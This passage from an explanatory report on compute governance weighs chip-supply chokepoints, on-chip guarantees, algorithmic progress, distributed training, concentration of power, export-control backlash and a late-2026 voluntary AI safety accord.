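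Petrie and colleagues argue that such an agreement could last if countries detected cheating quickly. Suppose a cheater has a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If losing is worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for complying. A higher chance of catastrophe or a lower value of winning would make complying the better choice.

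### Will the leads last long enough?

Aarne and two co-authors, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip guarantees, and then another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had started in December 2026, guarantees would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

| Layer | How long the lead may last |
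|---|---|
| Accelerator design (Nvidia) | Two to seven years until a rival matches it; four to nine until it loses half its share |
| High-bandwidth memory (three companies) | China's CXMT is about three years behind, and further behind in yield |
| Chip manufacturing (TSMC) | Probably still makes most accelerators in 2030 |
| EUV lithography (ASML) | Large-scale Chinese production is unlikely before 2030 |

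Cloud reporting, registries and location checks could all be working before any of these leads is likely to end, but on-chip guarantees might arrive after Nvidia has lost its dominance. In Ansari's two scenarios for manufacturing as a whole, governments lose the ability to require new chip features by about 2032 or about 2036, though both dates are illustrative. On-chip guarantees would arrive too late in the first scenario and one and a half to four years before the cutoff in the second, which leaves little room for delay.

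At the recent growth rate, delaying a mandate by a year would also leave 2.6 times as much capacity in use on chips without guarantees. New chips would make up 85% of capacity two years after the mandate started, or four years after if chips stopped improving and only their number kept growing. Slower improvement in chips might therefore prolong the use of old chips that regulators want to replace.

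### Losing Nvidia's dominance compared with losing the chokepoints

In the last quarter of 2025, a rule for Nvidia alone would have covered about 66% of new AI computing capacity. A rule for Nvidia and Google would have covered 87%, and adding AMD and Amazon would have brought it to 97%. If ten new designers took half of Nvidia's share, regulators would deal with 15 companies instead of five. They would have more paperwork and more chip designs to check, but the new designers would still need a foundry to make their chips.

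Regulators could simplify the job by applying the rule at TSMC, which makes the chips for all four American designers. For example, TSMC could refuse to make a large accelerator that lacked an approved identifier or security circuit. Taiwan's government would have to agree, or the United States would have to use the foreign direct product rule, as it did to cut off Huawei.

A second foundry in a friendly country would not change much either. If Samsung or Intel took half of TSMC's accelerator business, governments would have to supervise two or three foundries, and all of them would still need ASML's machines.

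With an independent supply chain, China could make chips without identifiers or guarantees, and no foreign company could stop it by withholding machines or memory chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make its own chips could gradually leave a FlexHEG agreement this way. The United States could also no longer offer China better chips in return for inspections, or could offer them only at a much lower price.

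The new supply chain wouldn't need a large market share to cause this problem. Huawei accounted for only 2.9% of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025, but that was about 130,000 H100-equivalents, over 60 times what DeepSeek used for V3. Some of those chips may have contained dies made by TSMC, so the figure may overstate what China could produce alone. Even so, China needs far less capacity for one large training run than it would need to compete with Nvidia.

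Some forms of compute governance would still work if compute became less concentrated. Governments could regulate data centres on their own territory, and satellites could find large ones elsewhere. But limits on another country's AI would depend on that country's consent, as nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Barnett therefore advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. Losing control over new chip production would be difficult to reverse, in Barnett's view, and the effects of better algorithms almost impossible to reverse. The main reason Barnett gives for acting early is that nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures such as a registry, but a weaker one for expensive measures,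 because the same uncertainty means they could prove unnecessary or already too late.

### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months, which is near the slow end of that range. At that rate, and with chip performance per dollar growing at its recent 49% a year, the cost of a given ability would fall 100-fold in 3.2 years. If performance per dollar doubled only every four years, the same fall would take 3.8 years, so slower hardware progress would do little to keep the limit useful.

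Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also improve the largest training runs, so the most capable models should still come from a few developers with very large data centres. Regulators can also raise or lower the threshold as technology changes. Aarne and Petrie add that those developers could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones.

This reply works when the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if a particular ability is dangerous however capable the defenders are. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used, so a specialised model could be dangerous yet fall below general compute limits. Researchers have also used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, and chip rules can do little about cases like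 these.

Developers may also learn to train large models across many small clusters. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates between its clusters only once every 38 minutes, which makes such training hard to recognise from network traffic. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and a large run would still need many chips in total. Barnett suggests lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, or limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, but either change would affect many more ordinary users.

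Rules on chips are also much better at preventing a dangerous model from being trained than at containing it afterward. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Who would control the controls?

Some proposals would give a great deal of power to whoever administers them. In one licensing scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expired would slow to 1% of its normal speed. If the US government issued the licences, it could disable data centres in other countries during a trade dispute. A hacker who broke into the system might be able to do the same. Large AI companies could also lobby for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

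Designers can reduce these dangers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve each rule, or using FlexHEG only to verify claims, with no ability to switch chips off. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and other small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules could leave nearly all computing unaffected. But under shared control, each government with a veto could block useful projects as well as dangerous ones.

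A harder objection to answer is that easy regulation conflicts with widespread ownership. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies, because chips in a few big data centres are easier to track. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and this policy would probably raise their share. Governments that adopted it would have to either rely on those companies to treat smaller customers and competitors fairly or regulate access as well.

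### Do controls create rival supply chains?

Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries chips encourages them to build supply chains without American involvement, which would eventually weaken compute governance. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls similarly speed up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones are easy to evade.

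Monitoring chips can also push buyers toward rival suppliers, even when no one is denied chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had either. A buyer who fears that its chips could be shut off from abroad has a reason to choose Huawei, even if Nvidia's chip is faster and cheaper.

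China would keep building its own chip industry even without compute governance, but how the rules are designed can still make alternatives more or less attractive. Location checks that only report where a chip is should worry buyers less than remote shut-off, and rules that also bind American data centres are easier to defend abroad. Neither would satisfy a government that wants independence from American technology for military reasons.

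### The voluntary accord and capability limits of late 2026

American policy towards AI developers was still mostly voluntary at the end of 2026. In September, Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

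Apart from Nvidia, the signers are all large AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about a third of the world's capacity, did not sign, and neither did AMD. The accord therefore covers the main developers of leading models but leaves out many of the companies that supply and own their chips. Auditing a developer doesn't require a concentrated supply chain, so this approach could continue if the hardware leads disappeared. But it requires each developer to take part, and it has no power over developers in China.

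OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. The Next Web reported that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

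A limit on a model's ability would avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because better algorithms could not get around it. But measuring ability requires access to the model, whereas an outsider can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its chips and electricity use. A country could therefore evade an ability limit by keeping a model secret, unless others could find the data centre that trained it.
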